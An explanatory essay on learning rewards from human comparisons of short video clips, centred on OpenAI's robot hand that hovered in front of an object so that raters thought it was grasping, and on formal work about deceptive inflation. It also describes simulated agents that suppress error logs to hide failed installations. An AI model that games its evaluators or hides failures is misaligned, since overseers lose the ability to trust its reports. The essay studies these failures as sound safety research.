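# How trained agents fooled people who judged short video clips

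## How an agent learns from people comparing short clips

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a computer program to do a task by asking people which of two samples of its behaviour is better. Researchers use it when people can recognise a task done well but cannot write a formula for it. Much later work builds on the version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint project of the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind. Its samples were video clips between one and two seconds long. People judging such short clips sometimes approve of behaviour that only looks right, and the program then learns to produce more of it.

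In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It chooses actions using a learned rule called its policy. At each step the agent receives a number, the reward, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates this with a thermostat. The agent reads the room temperature, turns the heater on or off, and gets a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater on and off at random. After many rounds, it turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when the room is warm, because those actions earned reward.

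The thermostat's reward fits on one line, but few interesting tasks have a reward that simple. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A programmer would have to compute the reward from the robot's sensors, and a rough formula often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted. A person could watch the robot and give the rewards instead, but systems that learn from rewards need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, which is too much to watch. In the 2017 paper, people judge only a small sample of the behaviour. Researchers then fit a model, called the reward predictor, to those judgments and use it to supply the reward for the rest.

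OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same task. The formula produced a backflip, but they found it much less elegant than the one learned from comparisons.

### The training loop

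Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the policy acts in a simulated robot's world or an Atari video game. The reward predictor assigns a number to every step, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total. The second process cuts pairs of clips from the recorded behaviour and sends them to a person, the rater, who compares them. The third refits the reward predictor to all the comparisons collected so far. The updated predictor then scores the policy's steps, and as the policy changes, its new behaviour supplies new clips.

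A clip is a sequence of consecutive steps, shown to the rater as video. Each step consists of what the agent observed and what it did. In the Atari games, a clip had 25 steps and lasted 1.7 seconds. In the robot tasks, it lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 steps depending on the task. Christiano and colleagues add in the conference version that the two clips in a pair almost never start from the same state, so the rater may have to compare a robot in full stride with one that is just starting to move. The rater can prefer either clip, call a tie, or answer "can't tell". The system discards the pair if the answer is "can't tell".

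It matters that people keep comparing clips while the agent trains. Christiano and colleagues also tried gathering all the comparisons at the start. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the same volley repeated endlessly. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) attributes this failure to the predictor's errors after feedback stops. The agent keeps exploring, so the predictor has to estimate rewards for situations no rater has judged, and where its estimates are too high, the agent learns the wrong behaviour. If feedback continues, a rater can catch such behaviour and mark it down, but only if it appears in a clip and looks bad there.

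### From choices to rewards

A rater gives no scores, only choices, so the method needs a rule that connects the two. Let R₁ be the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps of clip 1, and R₂ the same sum for clip 2. The assumed probability that the rater prefers clip 1 is

P₁ = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

and P₂, the probability for clip 2, is 1 − P₁. Each clip's weight thus rises exponentially with its summed reward, and the probability depends only on the gap between the sums. Statisticians know this as the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle: the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

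Fitting the predictor means adjusting it until these probabilities agree with the answers raters gave. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

loss = −(μ₁ ln P₁ + μ₂ ln P₂)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ record the rater's answer. They are 1 and 0 if the rater chose clip 1, 0 and 1 if the rater chose clip 2, and one half each for a tie. The total loss is the sum of the losses for all stored comparisons.

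Suppose the predictor gives clip 1 a total of 2 and clip 2 a total of 1. Then P₁ is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. If the rater picks clip 1, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the rater picks clip 2, the loss is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31. The unexpected choice also changes the predictor more, because the slope of the loss with respect to the gap between the totals has a size of 0.73 when the rater picks clip 2 and 0.27 when the rater picks clip 1. When the rater picks clip 2, training shifts predicted reward from clip 1 towards clip 2. Similar adjustments continue over thousands of comparisons until unexpected choices become rare.

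The rater's answer covers the whole clip and doesn't identify which of the 25 steps influenced the choice, so the predictor has to infer this from what preferred clips have in common. If raters keep preferring clips that look like success, the predictor assigns more reward to the features that make them look that way, whether or not the agent did the task.

Raters also sometimes press the wrong key. Under the plain formula, if a predictor rated one clip 10 points above the other, one such mistake would add a loss of about 10, and a few could distort the fit. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up by an overlapping team, expresses this by replacing P with 0.9P + 0.05. This barely changes the example above, where 0.73 becomes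 0.71. But no probability can now fall below 0.05, so the loss from a single wrong key is never more than about 3.

A random answer is right half the time, so the assumption amounts to an error rate of 5%. Ibarz and colleagues measured error rates between 5% and 10% among their own raters, so the assumed rate was roughly right, if a little low. But it accounts only for random mistakes. If a certain kind of behaviour misleads raters in the same direction every time, their answers are consistent, and the predictor will fit them as it would fit any other preference.

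*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) still uses the formula, with the same loss, to train simulated robots that must balance several goals. Lambert presents the formula as the standard way to build the reward models used to train chatbots.

### Which clips the rater gets

Rating time is scarce, so the system tries to show people informative pairs of clips. To do this, it keeps an ensemble of three reward predictors. Each one trains on its own random resample of the stored comparisons, which repeats some and omits others, so the predictors differ slightly. The system rescales their outputs to a common range and averages them to get the policy's reward.

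The system draws candidate pairs of clips from the agent's latest behaviour, about ten times as many as it needs. Each predictor estimates which clip the rater would prefer, and the system sends the rater the pairs with the widest spread of estimates. If the three predictors put the chance that clip 1 wins at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the pair is a strong candidate. If all three estimate 0.5, it is not, even though each prediction is quite uncertain, because the system measures disagreement between the predictors.

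It is doubtful that picking pairs by the predictors' disagreement helps. Christiano and colleagues call the method a crude approximation and report that in some tasks it made performance worse than picking pairs at random. Ibarz and colleagues found no improvement over random picks and dropped the ensemble, which also slowed their updates. Adikari and colleagues, using a related measure of uncertainty, got only a modest gain. When all three predictors have learned from the same clips that fooled raters, they will also tend to overrate the same behaviour, and a pair on which they agree is unlikely to be sent back to raters.

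### How much the raters saw

Most of the raters were contractors who knew neither the simulated environments nor the algorithm. They got a one- or two-sentence description of each task and a page of instructions, then answered a query every 3 to 5 seconds on average. Each of the eight robot tasks used 700 comparisons, or 35 minutes to an hour of work. For two of these tasks, one of the researchers did the rating because time was short. Each Atari game used 5,500 comparisons, or roughly five hours of work. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing, and concluded that asking people for less feedback would bring little further benefit.

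On the robot tasks, an agent trained on 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. The Atari results were more mixed. Agents learned substantially on most of the seven games but failed outright on a few.

Raters saw about 0.55% of what the game-playing agent did in training. Each comparison showed two clips of 25 steps, so 5,500 comparisons covered at most 275,000 of its 50 million training steps. At 15 steps per second, that is five hours of footage out of about 39 days of continuous play. Ibarz and colleagues make the same calculation for their own Atari agents, with 6,800 comparisons and 340,000 steps, and also get less than 1%. For the backflip, raters compared 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips, which is 45 minutes of video, or around 1% of the robot's roughly 70 hours of practice. Leike and colleagues give a figure of 0.1% in their announcement without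 showing how they reached it, but by the paper's own counts the share appears to be several times larger.

Raters were asked for comparisons more often early in training than late. In the Atari runs, the first 500 comparisons showed an untrained agent pressing buttons at random. After that, the rate of queries fell roughly in proportion to 5 million / (T + 5 million), where T is the amount of training so far. Ibarz and colleagues used the same schedule and counted T in agent steps, so by the end of a run of 50 million steps the rate was one eleventh of what it had been at the start. Asking more often early on makes sense because a predictor that is wrong at the outset can permanently misdirect the policy. But it also means that people see the agent least often once it is skilled, when it is most able to find behaviour that scores well for the wrong reasons.

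The rater judges only half a percent of the agent's behaviour, and the predictor must extend those verdicts to the rest. Each clip is also incomplete. It leaves out what happened before it and what resulted from it, and it shows only what a camera or a game screen can show. For instance, the standard versions of the robot tasks penalise the agent for using large torques, the twisting forces at its joints. Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because a person watching a video cannot see torques and so cannot be expected to prefer small ones.

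They could do so because the robot can run or hop without the penalty, and because they knew in advance what the video didn't show. This is harder when the video doesn't show whether the robot has done the task. For example, OpenAI wanted to train a robot to grasp objects, but the robot instead put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

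## The robot hand that only appeared to grasp

The only first-hand account of the robot hand is a short passage in OpenAI's announcement of 13 June 2017, by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray. Under the heading "Challenges", they warn that the method works only as well as the rater's sense of what correct behaviour looks like, and that in some domains agents can learn policies that "trick the evaluators". Their one example is a robot meant to grasp items. It put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it "only appeared to be grasping ...". An animation shows the behaviour and the thick white lines that the researchers added to help raters judge depth.

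For the backflip, the same three authors report the number of comparisons, the rater's time and the robot's hours of practice, and they print the code for the reward formula they wrote by hand. They give no figures for the grasping robot. The announcement leaves out how many comparisons the run used, how long the clips were, who rated them, how often the robot really grasped anything, and how much the white lines helped.

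None of the eight simulated robotics tasks in the accompanying paper involves grasping. In five of them a body has to travel or stay upright, and in two the agent balances a pendulum. The eighth, Reacher, is the closest to grasping. Christiano and colleagues asked raters to prefer the clip where a green dot on a robot arm stayed nearer to a red dot. The paper also covers three behaviours that the researchers invented: the backflip, a robot moving forward on one leg, and a car keeping level with traffic in the Atari game Enduro.

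The grasping run has no published learning curve or instructions to raters. The people who worked on the method reported the behaviour and showed it, which is good evidence that it happened at least once but very weak evidence about how often such things happen. The claim about "some domains" rests on this single example.

### What later accounts add

Many people know the case from retellings, which include details missing from the announcement. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) presents it as one of several cases in which an agent met the literal terms of a task without achieving the intended result. Two of its nine authors, Jan Leike and Shane Legg, had worked on the 2017 paper. *Specification gaming* says the agent fooled the rater by "hovering" between the camera and the object, which suggests that the hand stayed in place without touching anything. A text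 description of the animation mentions a simulated hand near a yellow sphere on a platform, with a red sphere floating above it, but the red sphere is not explained. The animation is also credited to the 2017 paper, which has no grasping task.

The longest and most recent retelling is in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which collects 26 stories about AI systems that surprised their developers. Sixteen of the stories are new to the collection, many of them told by the researchers involved, but the grasping robot is not one of the sixteen. The paper's list of sources traces it to OpenAI's announcement, so the details the paper adds are not new testimony.

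Dharna and colleagues describe a robot with a claw and people watching it from a single perspective. The single perspective is a fair inference from OpenAI's mention of "the camera". They also write that the agent never learned the fine motor skills needed to handle objects. This is plausible, but OpenAI didn't report whether the robot could grasp. If it could grasp but hovered because that was easier, that would be a different case from never having managed a grasp.

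Dharna and colleagues also add a detail that changes the rater's job. They describe a person looking at the screen to judge whether the robot was holding the object, but in OpenAI's method the rater sees two clips and picks the better one. A rater who answers yes or no can reject every clip of an untrained robot, while one who compares clips will often prefer one failure to another, and that preference counts as evidence about the task. The retelling also quotes OpenAI at length, but it joins passages from different parts of the announcement and cuts the reference to the white lines without marking the cut, so it describes the repair only as unspecified "visual cues".

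Wiblin (2017) interviewed Amodei a few weeks after the announcement, in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. Amodei explained the method and talked about the backflip. When he discussed the remaining problems, he said that "you don't want AI systems tricking you", but he didn't mention the hand as an example.

### How training could have produced the behaviour

Nobody has published the comparisons from the grasping run, so the following is a reconstruction based on how the method works.

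At first the hand moves at random. In the paper's robot tasks, 175 of the 700 comparisons, or a quarter, came from an untrained policy. If the grasping run was similar, raters first saw many clips in which the hand did nothing useful. To grasp an object, the hand must reach it, close around it and hold on, and random movements would almost never produce that sequence. But they would fairly often move the hand between the camera and the object, making the two overlap on screen.

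Suppose a rater compares one of these clips with one of the hand waving in empty space. Neither shows a grasp, but in the first the hand seems to be at the object, so the rater picks that clip. One such choice has little effect, but after a number of them the reward predictor learns to give more reward when the hand is in that position.

Training then changes the policy to get more reward, and the hand spends more time in front of the object. In new clips of this behaviour, the rater compares one overlapping hand with another and prefers the one whose fingers line up better with the object's outline. Each round makes the grasp look more convincing without requiring the hand to touch anything. The agent needs no information about the camera or the rater, because it receives a number at each step that is higher when the hand is in a region between the camera and the object.

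Raters' approval of both real and false grasps is enough to explain why real ones didn't eventually win. Suppose raters prefer a clip that looks like a grasp, real or not, to a clip of the hand elsewhere nine times out of ten. Under the plain Bradley–Terry formula, the predictor fits this by making the preferred clip's total higher by ln 9, or about 2.2. If raters compare a real grasp with a false one and call it a tie, the loss is lowest when the two totals are equal, so the predictor learns to value them equally.

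The policy will then favour whichever is easier, grasping the object or hovering in front of it. Suppose a half-trained hand succeeds in one out of ten attempts at a real grasp, and the other nine look like failures. On average, an attempt earns 0.22 more reward than leaving the hand elsewhere. If the same hand can place itself in front of the object eight times out of ten, trying to do so earns about 1.8 more, or eight times as much. These numbers are invented, but hovering is probably much easier than grasping, because it takes one movement and grasping takes several in the right order. Once the policy mostly hovers, it also practises grasping less, so grasping stays difficult.

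The reconstruction assumes that raters believed they were seeing a grasp. They might instead have known that the hand was empty and given it credit for getting close. Christiano and colleagues found something similar in Enduro, where raters tended to reward any progress towards passing other cars. This helped the agent do better than one trained on the game's own score. With the robot, credit for getting close could have left the hand stuck near the object without fooling anyone. But OpenAI wrote that the robot appeared to be grasping and presented it as a case of tricked evaluators, which counts against this explanation. Only the raters' answers could show how often they were fooled rather than being generous.

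### Wrong labels and wrong predictions

If the reconstruction is right, the rater made the first mistake by choosing the worse clip because it looked better. The predictor then correctly fitted this wrong label. A wrong prediction is a different error, in which the raters' answers are right but the predictor gives high reward to behaviour they would have marked down if they had seen it. The two are easy to confuse because both lead to an agent that scores well but does the task badly.

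The Pong agent that rallied endlessly instead of trying to score is an unusually clear example of a wrong prediction, because the agent went wrong even though its labels were correct. Christiano and colleagues had collected its comparisons only at the start of training. A program, rather than a person, compared the clips using the game's true score, so the labels didn't depend on how the clips looked.

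Christiano and colleagues explain that the agent's behaviour shifts as it trains, so a predictor fitted to early clips captures only part of the true reward. They don't say which part was missing in Pong, but it was probably the value of scoring. A beginner often misses the ball and rarely gets it past the opponent, so early clips would contain plenty of evidence that missing is bad and little evidence that scoring is good. A predictor trained on those clips would not penalise an endless rally, because it contains no misses. Leike and colleagues describe the failure as what happens when human feedback stops early, which makes it sound closer to the robot hand than it was, because the feedback in the experiment reported in the paper came from the program.

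OpenAI's account suggests that the hand was mainly a case of wrong labels. It attributes the weakness to the raters' judgment of what looks correct. The repair it reports, adding white lines to help raters judge depth, changed what they saw, and it mentions no change to the predictor or the learning algorithm. Help with judging depth would have been pointless if raters had already recognised the hovering hand as a failure. However, a run with the lines would presumably have collected new comparisons as well, and OpenAI reports no run with new comparisons but no lines. Some of the improvement might therefore have come from the extra answers alone.

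More feedback affects the two errors differently. If comparisons continue while a Pong agent rallies endlessly, a clip of rallying will eventually be compared with one in which the agent scores. The scoring clip is rated higher, and the predictor starts giving more reward for points. The agent must still win a point occasionally, because two clips of rallying get the same score and comparing them gives the predictor no information about winning. In practice, 3,300 answers from the program, spread over the whole of training, were enough to bring the Pong agent close to one trained on the true score.

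The same procedure sends clips of the hovering hand back to a rater who has the same view as before. If the rater is fooled again, the new answer reinforces the predictor's mistake. New answers would help if the illusion sometimes failed, for instance if the hand drifted sideways and exposed a gap between the fingers and the object. But a clip that exposes the gap loses its comparison, and training makes the behaviour in losing clips rarer, so over time the agent would produce fewer clips that could correct the rater.

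Krakovna and colleagues similarly distinguish faulty human feedback from poor generalisation as sources of error in a learned reward, and they give the robot hand as their example of faulty feedback. They write that additional feedback can correct an agent's attempts to exploit a faulty reward model. This is sound advice for the Pong agent, but it applies to the hand only if the additional feedback comes from someone who can see whether the hand is holding anything.

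### What the predictor could have known

In the paper's robot tasks, raters watched video, while the reward predictor received the simulator's own measurements and the agent's actions. The predictor therefore wasn't fooled by looking at the same misleading picture as the rater. The backflip formula in OpenAI's announcement gives an idea of these measurements. It takes the robot's height from one entry in a list of numbers and the speed of its backward roll from another. The predictor for these tasks was a neural network with two layers of 64 units, which is enough to combine a short list of numbers but much smaller than networks that typically interpret video.

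The Atari predictor's input was closer to what the rater saw. It received the last four screens of the game, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels.

OpenAI hasn't stated which arrangement the grasping run used. If it was the same as in the other robot tasks, and the measurements included the positions of the hand and the object, the predictor could have detected the trick by calculating the distance between them. But the loss measures only how well the predictor's output matches the raters' judgments. If raters liked a hand hovering ten centimetres in front of the object as much as a hand gripping it, a predictor that gave the hovering hand a low reward would have a higher loss, and training would push it back towards their ratings.

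Accurate measurements can even help the predictor reproduce the raters' mistake. If the camera is fixed, the positions of the hand and the object determine whether they overlap on screen. The predictor can learn from the coordinates which positions look like a grasp to a rater and reliably reward them, including positions that no rater has judged.

If someone with a better view corrected the comparisons, a predictor that uses position measurements could learn to distinguish a grip from a near miss without any change to its design. A predictor that uses only the raters' video would have difficulty even with the corrected labels, because a real grasp and a well-placed hovering hand might look almost identical in the video.

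### Telling the errors apart

A second rater with a better view could help show which error occurred. Both raters would compare a clip of the hand hovering in front of the object with a clip of a clumsy but real grasp. The ordinary rater would see only the usual video, while the second would also get a side view or a simulator readout showing whether the fingers touch the object. The researchers would then check which clip the predictor scores higher.

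If the ordinary rater and the predictor both favour the hovering hand and the second rater chooses the real grasp, the label is wrong. If both raters choose the real grasp and only the predictor favours hovering, the prediction is wrong. The ordinary rater has to judge this pair rather than rely on old answers, because the predictor may be giving high reward to behaviour that nobody has compared.

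A single pair is weak evidence, since raters also make careless mistakes. An ordinary rater as careless as the raters in Ibarz and colleagues' study would disagree with a perfectly informed one on about 5 to 10 of 100 pairs through carelessness alone. If they disagreed on 60, and the ordinary rater chose the hovering hand in nearly all of those, carelessness could not explain it. The test might also find both errors in one run. Raters might be fooled only when the hand neatly covers the object, while the predictor also rewards a hand well off to one side, which the same raters would immediately reject.

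If researchers found that the predictions were wrong, they could keep collecting comparisons but draw more of them from the behaviour that the predictor overrates. If the labels were wrong, they would have to change what the rater sees or knows. OpenAI's white lines changed what the raters saw, but the authors don't report a test like this one or explain how they discovered that the hand was empty. Someone must have noticed what the raters had missed, perhaps by looking from another angle, checking the simulator's measurements, or watching for longer than a clip lasts.

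## How a partial view becomes a wrong reward

When the camera doesn't show whether the hand is holding the object, raters have to guess, and the guess affects which clip they choose. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out mathematically which policies training favours when raters see only part of what happened, and how much of the true reward a learning system could recover if it knew how raters guess.

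### From the rater's guess to the agent's reward

In the model, the world is a sequence of states, one for each step. For the grasping robot, a state would record where the fingers and the object are and whether they touch. Each state has a true reward, which expresses what the rater wants, and the rewards over a run add up to its true return, G. The agent can access the full state, but the rater sees only the output of an observation function, which for the robot is the camera's picture. Different states can produce the same picture.

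From the pictures, the rater forms a belief: a set of probabilities for the things that might have happened. Lang and colleagues don't assume that these probabilities are accurate, only that they add up to 1. The apparent return of a run is the average of the true returns of all the possibilities, weighted by the rater's belief B:

G_obs(run) = Σ B(possible run | what the rater saw) × G(possible run)

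Raters then choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, using apparent returns. But researchers fit the reward predictor as if the raters had seen everything, which means attributing each preference to what happened, even if it came from what the rater thought had happened. With unlimited comparisons, the predictor therefore learns G_obs, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best.

A policy's true score, J, is its average true return over all the runs it produces, and its apparent score, J_obs, is its average apparent return over the same runs. Training raises J_obs, even though people want a high J.

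The two scores differ because the rater doesn't know the policy. Lang and colleagues prove that the scores would be equal if the rater knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, even if the rater saw nothing. Someone who knew that a robot only hovers would discount every apparent grasp. Real raters don't know this, and the policy changes while they work, so a guess that was reasonable early in training can be badly wrong later.

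### A grasping robot in numbers

The following numbers are invented. A held object is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. When the hand and the object overlap on screen, the rater believes with probability 0.7 that the robot is holding the object. When the hand visibly misses, the clip counts as 0.

A weak grasper grasps the object 20% of the time and visibly misses otherwise. Its true score is 0.20, but the rater is only 70% sure of each real grasp, so its apparent score is 0.14. A hoverer never grasps anything, but 95% of the time it places its hand in front of the object, and the rater is 70% sure that each of these attempts is a grasp. Its true score is 0, but its apparent score is 0.95 × 0.7, or 0.665. Training on this rater's comparisons would favour the hoverer by a wide margin.

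Lang and colleagues measure the rater's mistakes in each direction. The overestimation error of a run is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which the true return exceeds the apparent one, or again zero. Averaging these over each policy's runs, with a perfect grasper added for comparison, gives:

| Policy | True score | Apparent score | Average overestimation | Average underestimation |
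|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak grasper | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Hoverer | 0 | 0.665 | 0.665 | 0 |
| Perfect grasper | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 |

A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if its average overestimation error and its apparent score are both higher. The hoverer meets both conditions relative to the weak grasper. It meets only the first relative to the perfect grasper, because its apparent score of 0.665 is lower than the perfect grasper's 0.70.

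Lang and colleagues judge whether an agent is deceptive by comparing it with the truly best policy, and this choice of reference matters a great deal. Emmons, a co-author, told Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* that without a sensible reference, an agent might count as deceptive for standing still when it could have read the rater a phone book, because that would have left the rater better informed.

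Emmons illustrated the paper's other kind of failure, overjustification, with a child who has to clean the house. The child takes a longer route with the broom, through the living room, so that his parents can see him working. They know more about what he is doing, but the cleaning takes longer and they can't watch television in peace. Formally, a policy shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and its true score are both lower than the reference's.

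A robot could do the same by turning each object towards the camera after grasping it. Suppose this removes all doubt about whether the grasp succeeded, but the weak grasper drops some objects and its success rate falls from 20% to 15%. Its apparent score rises from 0.14 to 0.15, so training reinforces the turning even though the robot does the task less well.

The formal definition of overjustification covers more than the broom story. The hoverer also meets it relative to either grasper, because its true score is lower and its underestimation error is zero. The error is zero because the hoverer never does anything good that a rater could underrate. Since the hoverer meets the definition without demonstrating anything, meeting it doesn't show that an agent has kept its rater better informed.

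### Why the worse policy can win

The main theorem of Lang and colleagues compares the policy with the highest apparent score and the policy with the highest true score. It assumes deterministic observations, meaning the same behaviour always produces the same picture. If the best-looking policy isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't tie for best-looking, then compared with the truly best policy, the best-looking one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

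The proof needs only a little arithmetic. For any run, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error equals the apparent return minus the true return. The same holds for the averages, so for any policy

average overestimation − average underestimation = J_obs − J

When one policy looks better than another but is really worse, its J_obs is higher and its J is lower, so the right-hand side is larger for that policy. The left-hand side must be larger too, so the policy must have more overestimation or less underestimation. More overestimation with a higher apparent score is called deceptive inflation. Less underestimation with a lower true score is called overjustification.

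In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) restate the result as an inequality. They define a policy's evaluation error as J_obs − J. If a worse policy wins, its evaluation error must exceed the best policy's by at least the true score lost. The inequality holds for the weak grasper and the hoverer, whose evaluation errors are −0.06 and 0.665. These differ by 0.725, but the loss in true score is only 0.20, so the hoverer would still have won with a much lower observed score.

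Since the proof is mostly bookkeeping, the theorem gives no estimate of how often such policies arise or how much harm they do. It also doesn't quite fit the robot hand. In the example, the perfect grasper looks better than the hoverer, and even a hoverer that achieved overlap every time would only tie with the grasper at 0.70. An agent that could find the best-looking policy would have no reason to prefer hovering. Explaining the robot hand therefore also requires assuming that hovering is much easier to learn than reliable grasping.

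With that premise, the relevant comparison is between the hoverer and the weak grasper. The proof covers it because the arithmetic works for any two policies where one looks better but is worse. In the interview with Filan, Emmons said he believed the theorem would fail if the reference were an arbitrary policy. This is true if the reference is worse than the trained policy, but the lemma in his paper covers any reference that is truly better and looks worse.

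In this example, the rater's trust in the picture makes little difference. If the rater's belief fell from 0.7 to 0.1, the weak grasper's apparent score would be 0.02 and the hoverer's 0.095. Hovering looks better whenever the robot can produce an overlap more often than a grasp, as long as the rater gives an overlap some credit.

Lang and colleagues construct a case in which no way of choosing between runs leads to the best policy. Two outcomes look the same to raters, but the better one is harder to reach because attempts at it sometimes end in a visible failure. If raters prefer these two outcomes to the visible failure, training selects the worse of the two because the agent can reach it every time. If they prefer the visible failure, training selects that instead.

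Scepticism helps more when the agent can prove what it did. The showy grasper's apparent score is 0.15 regardless of how raters judge an ordinary overlap. That is far below the hoverer's 0.665, but above the 0.095 that a hoverer gets from a very sceptical rater. The drawback is overjustification, where raters suspect too much and the agent puts its effort into proving its innocence. Filan and Emmons discuss the trade-off between this and the agent hiding things when raters suspect too little.

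### When the learner knows what raters believe

The reward goes wrong when the predictor treats the rater's guess as fact, so one possible remedy is to model the guess. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) illustrates this with OpenAI's robot hand. Suppose the hand is only in front of the ball, but the rater believes it has grasped the ball and approves. If the learning system accounts for that belief, it can take the approval as evidence that grasping is good, and train the agent to grasp.

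This sounds like a complete solution, but often it isn't. In the numerical example, the rater's choices reveal that an overlap has an apparent return of 0.7, counting a visible miss as 0. Let h be the value of holding the object and e the value of an empty hand in front of it. A learner that knows the rater's belief can write

0.7h + 0.3e = 0.7

The true values, h = 1 and e = 0, satisfy this equation, but two other pairs do too. One is h = 0.7 and e = 0.7, which ordinary training would learn. The other is h = 0 and e = 2.33, which would make hovering the goal and grasping worthless. All three pairs predict the same choices for every comparison, so no number of further comparisons of this kind could distinguish them.

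Lang and colleagues call what remains undetermined the ambiguity, and they characterise it exactly. Two return functions produce the same choices if, apart from a constant, their difference averages to zero under every belief that the rater's observations can produce. The difference must also be one that could come from assigning rewards to states. In their notation, B is the matrix of beliefs, which turns true returns into apparent ones, and Γ is the matrix that adds up state rewards into returns. The ambiguity is then

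ker B ∩ im Γ

The first part contains every change in the returns that B maps to zero, and the second contains every return function that some state reward could produce. If zero is the only element in both, the rater's choices determine the true return up to a constant.

A second kind of clip can remove the ambiguity. Suppose the rater is only 0.2 sure of a grasp when the object's shadow is visible. These clips add the equation 0.2h + 0.8e = 0.2, and the only values that satisfy both equations are h = 1 and e = 0. The equations can be solved together because h and e are the same in both, since the reward depends on the state and not on how it looks. But if the rater were 0.7 sure with or without the shadow, the second equation would repeat the first. Emmons gave Filan a similar explanation, that each judgment combines several possible outcomes and the learner can separate them only if different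 observations combine them in different proportions.

Without such variety, correcting for beliefs can make matters worse. In the example, ordinary training values a real grasp as highly as a fake one, but a learner using the correct beliefs could settle on h = 0 and e = 2.33, and would then avoid real grasps. Lang and colleagues give a similar example, in which ordinary training finds the right policy but some of the return functions that fit the rater's choices lead to a wrong one.

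### The software-installation experiments

Lang and colleagues tried both kinds of training on two small simulated tasks in which an agent installs software and the rater reads the log. In the first, the agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a package for computing on graphics cards. Installing the drivers adds 1 to the reward, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also try to install CUDA with a command that discards error messages, and a failure hidden this way subtracts 1 more. A log that shows only the driver installation could mean that the agent stopped there or that it tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error.

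When CUDA has a 50% chance of installing, the best policy is to attempt the installation with normal logging, which has a true score of 3.5, compared with 3.0 for hiding errors. But if the rater thinks a silent log has a 50% chance of concealing a failure, hiding errors has an apparent score of 4.5, so training selects it. A visible failure always lowers the apparent score by 5, while a silent log lowers it by 6 times the probability that the rater assigns to a hidden failure. Normal logging therefore has the higher apparent score only if that probability is above five sixths, and few raters are likely to be that suspicious of a log with no errors.

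A more suspicious rater causes a different failure when CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing. The agent should then stop after installing the drivers, for a true score of 1. But a rater who is 90% sure that a log with no mention of CUDA hides a failed install would score stopping at −4.4. Training therefore selects an openly logged attempt that will probably fail, with a true score of −2.5, because the rater scores it higher on average than stopping.

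In the second task, the agent installs the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, a Python library. A successful NumPy installation produces no message unless the agent turns on a long log, which the rater dislikes. The table shows what the agent did after installing Python, for ordinary training and for training that corrects for the rater's beliefs.

| Task and chance of success | Rater's belief about a silent log | Ordinary training | Belief-aware training | Truly best |
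|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors | Logs normally |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Attempts it openly | Stops | Stops |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | Stops | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | Installs with long log | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |

Belief-aware training found the best policy in three of the four cases, and ordinary training found it in none. The trusting rater in the third row most resembles the one watching the robot hand, because the agent skips the job and the rater gives it credit anyway.

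The first row fails because a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so the rater's choices determine only the average value of the two possibilities. The second row has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute its success to luck. Only the NumPy results follow from the theory. A silent log in that case could mean that the agent stopped or that it installed NumPy quietly, but other, unambiguous logs determine the value of stopping, so only the value of installing quietly is unknown.

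These experiments involved no people. A program calculated the exact probability of each choice for 28 pairs of runs, and the belief-aware learner received the rater's exact beliefs. All ten training runs in each setting produced the same policy, as expected when so little is left to chance. The results are good evidence that the correction works as expected mathematically, but they don't test whether anyone could find out what real raters believe.

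### Where the beliefs could come from

Lang and Forré suppose that a person rating a robot thinks in terms of features, such as whether the robot is holding the ball. In their model, the rater's belief is an estimate of how strongly each feature is present, and the value of a run is a weighted sum of its features. They consider it unrealistic for a rater to assign a probability to every possible sequence of joint positions, and there would be too many sequences to write down.

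This simplifies the grasping example. If the rater cares only about whether the robot is holding the object, an empty hand in front of the object is worth 0, the same as a visible miss. Fixing e at 0 removes the ambiguity, and the equation gives h = 1. But this requires identifying the feature that matters to the rater and detecting it in the full state. If a simulator can detect whether the robot is holding the object, a programmer could almost reward that directly, without using raters. The approach is more useful when many features matter and nobody knows how people weigh them.

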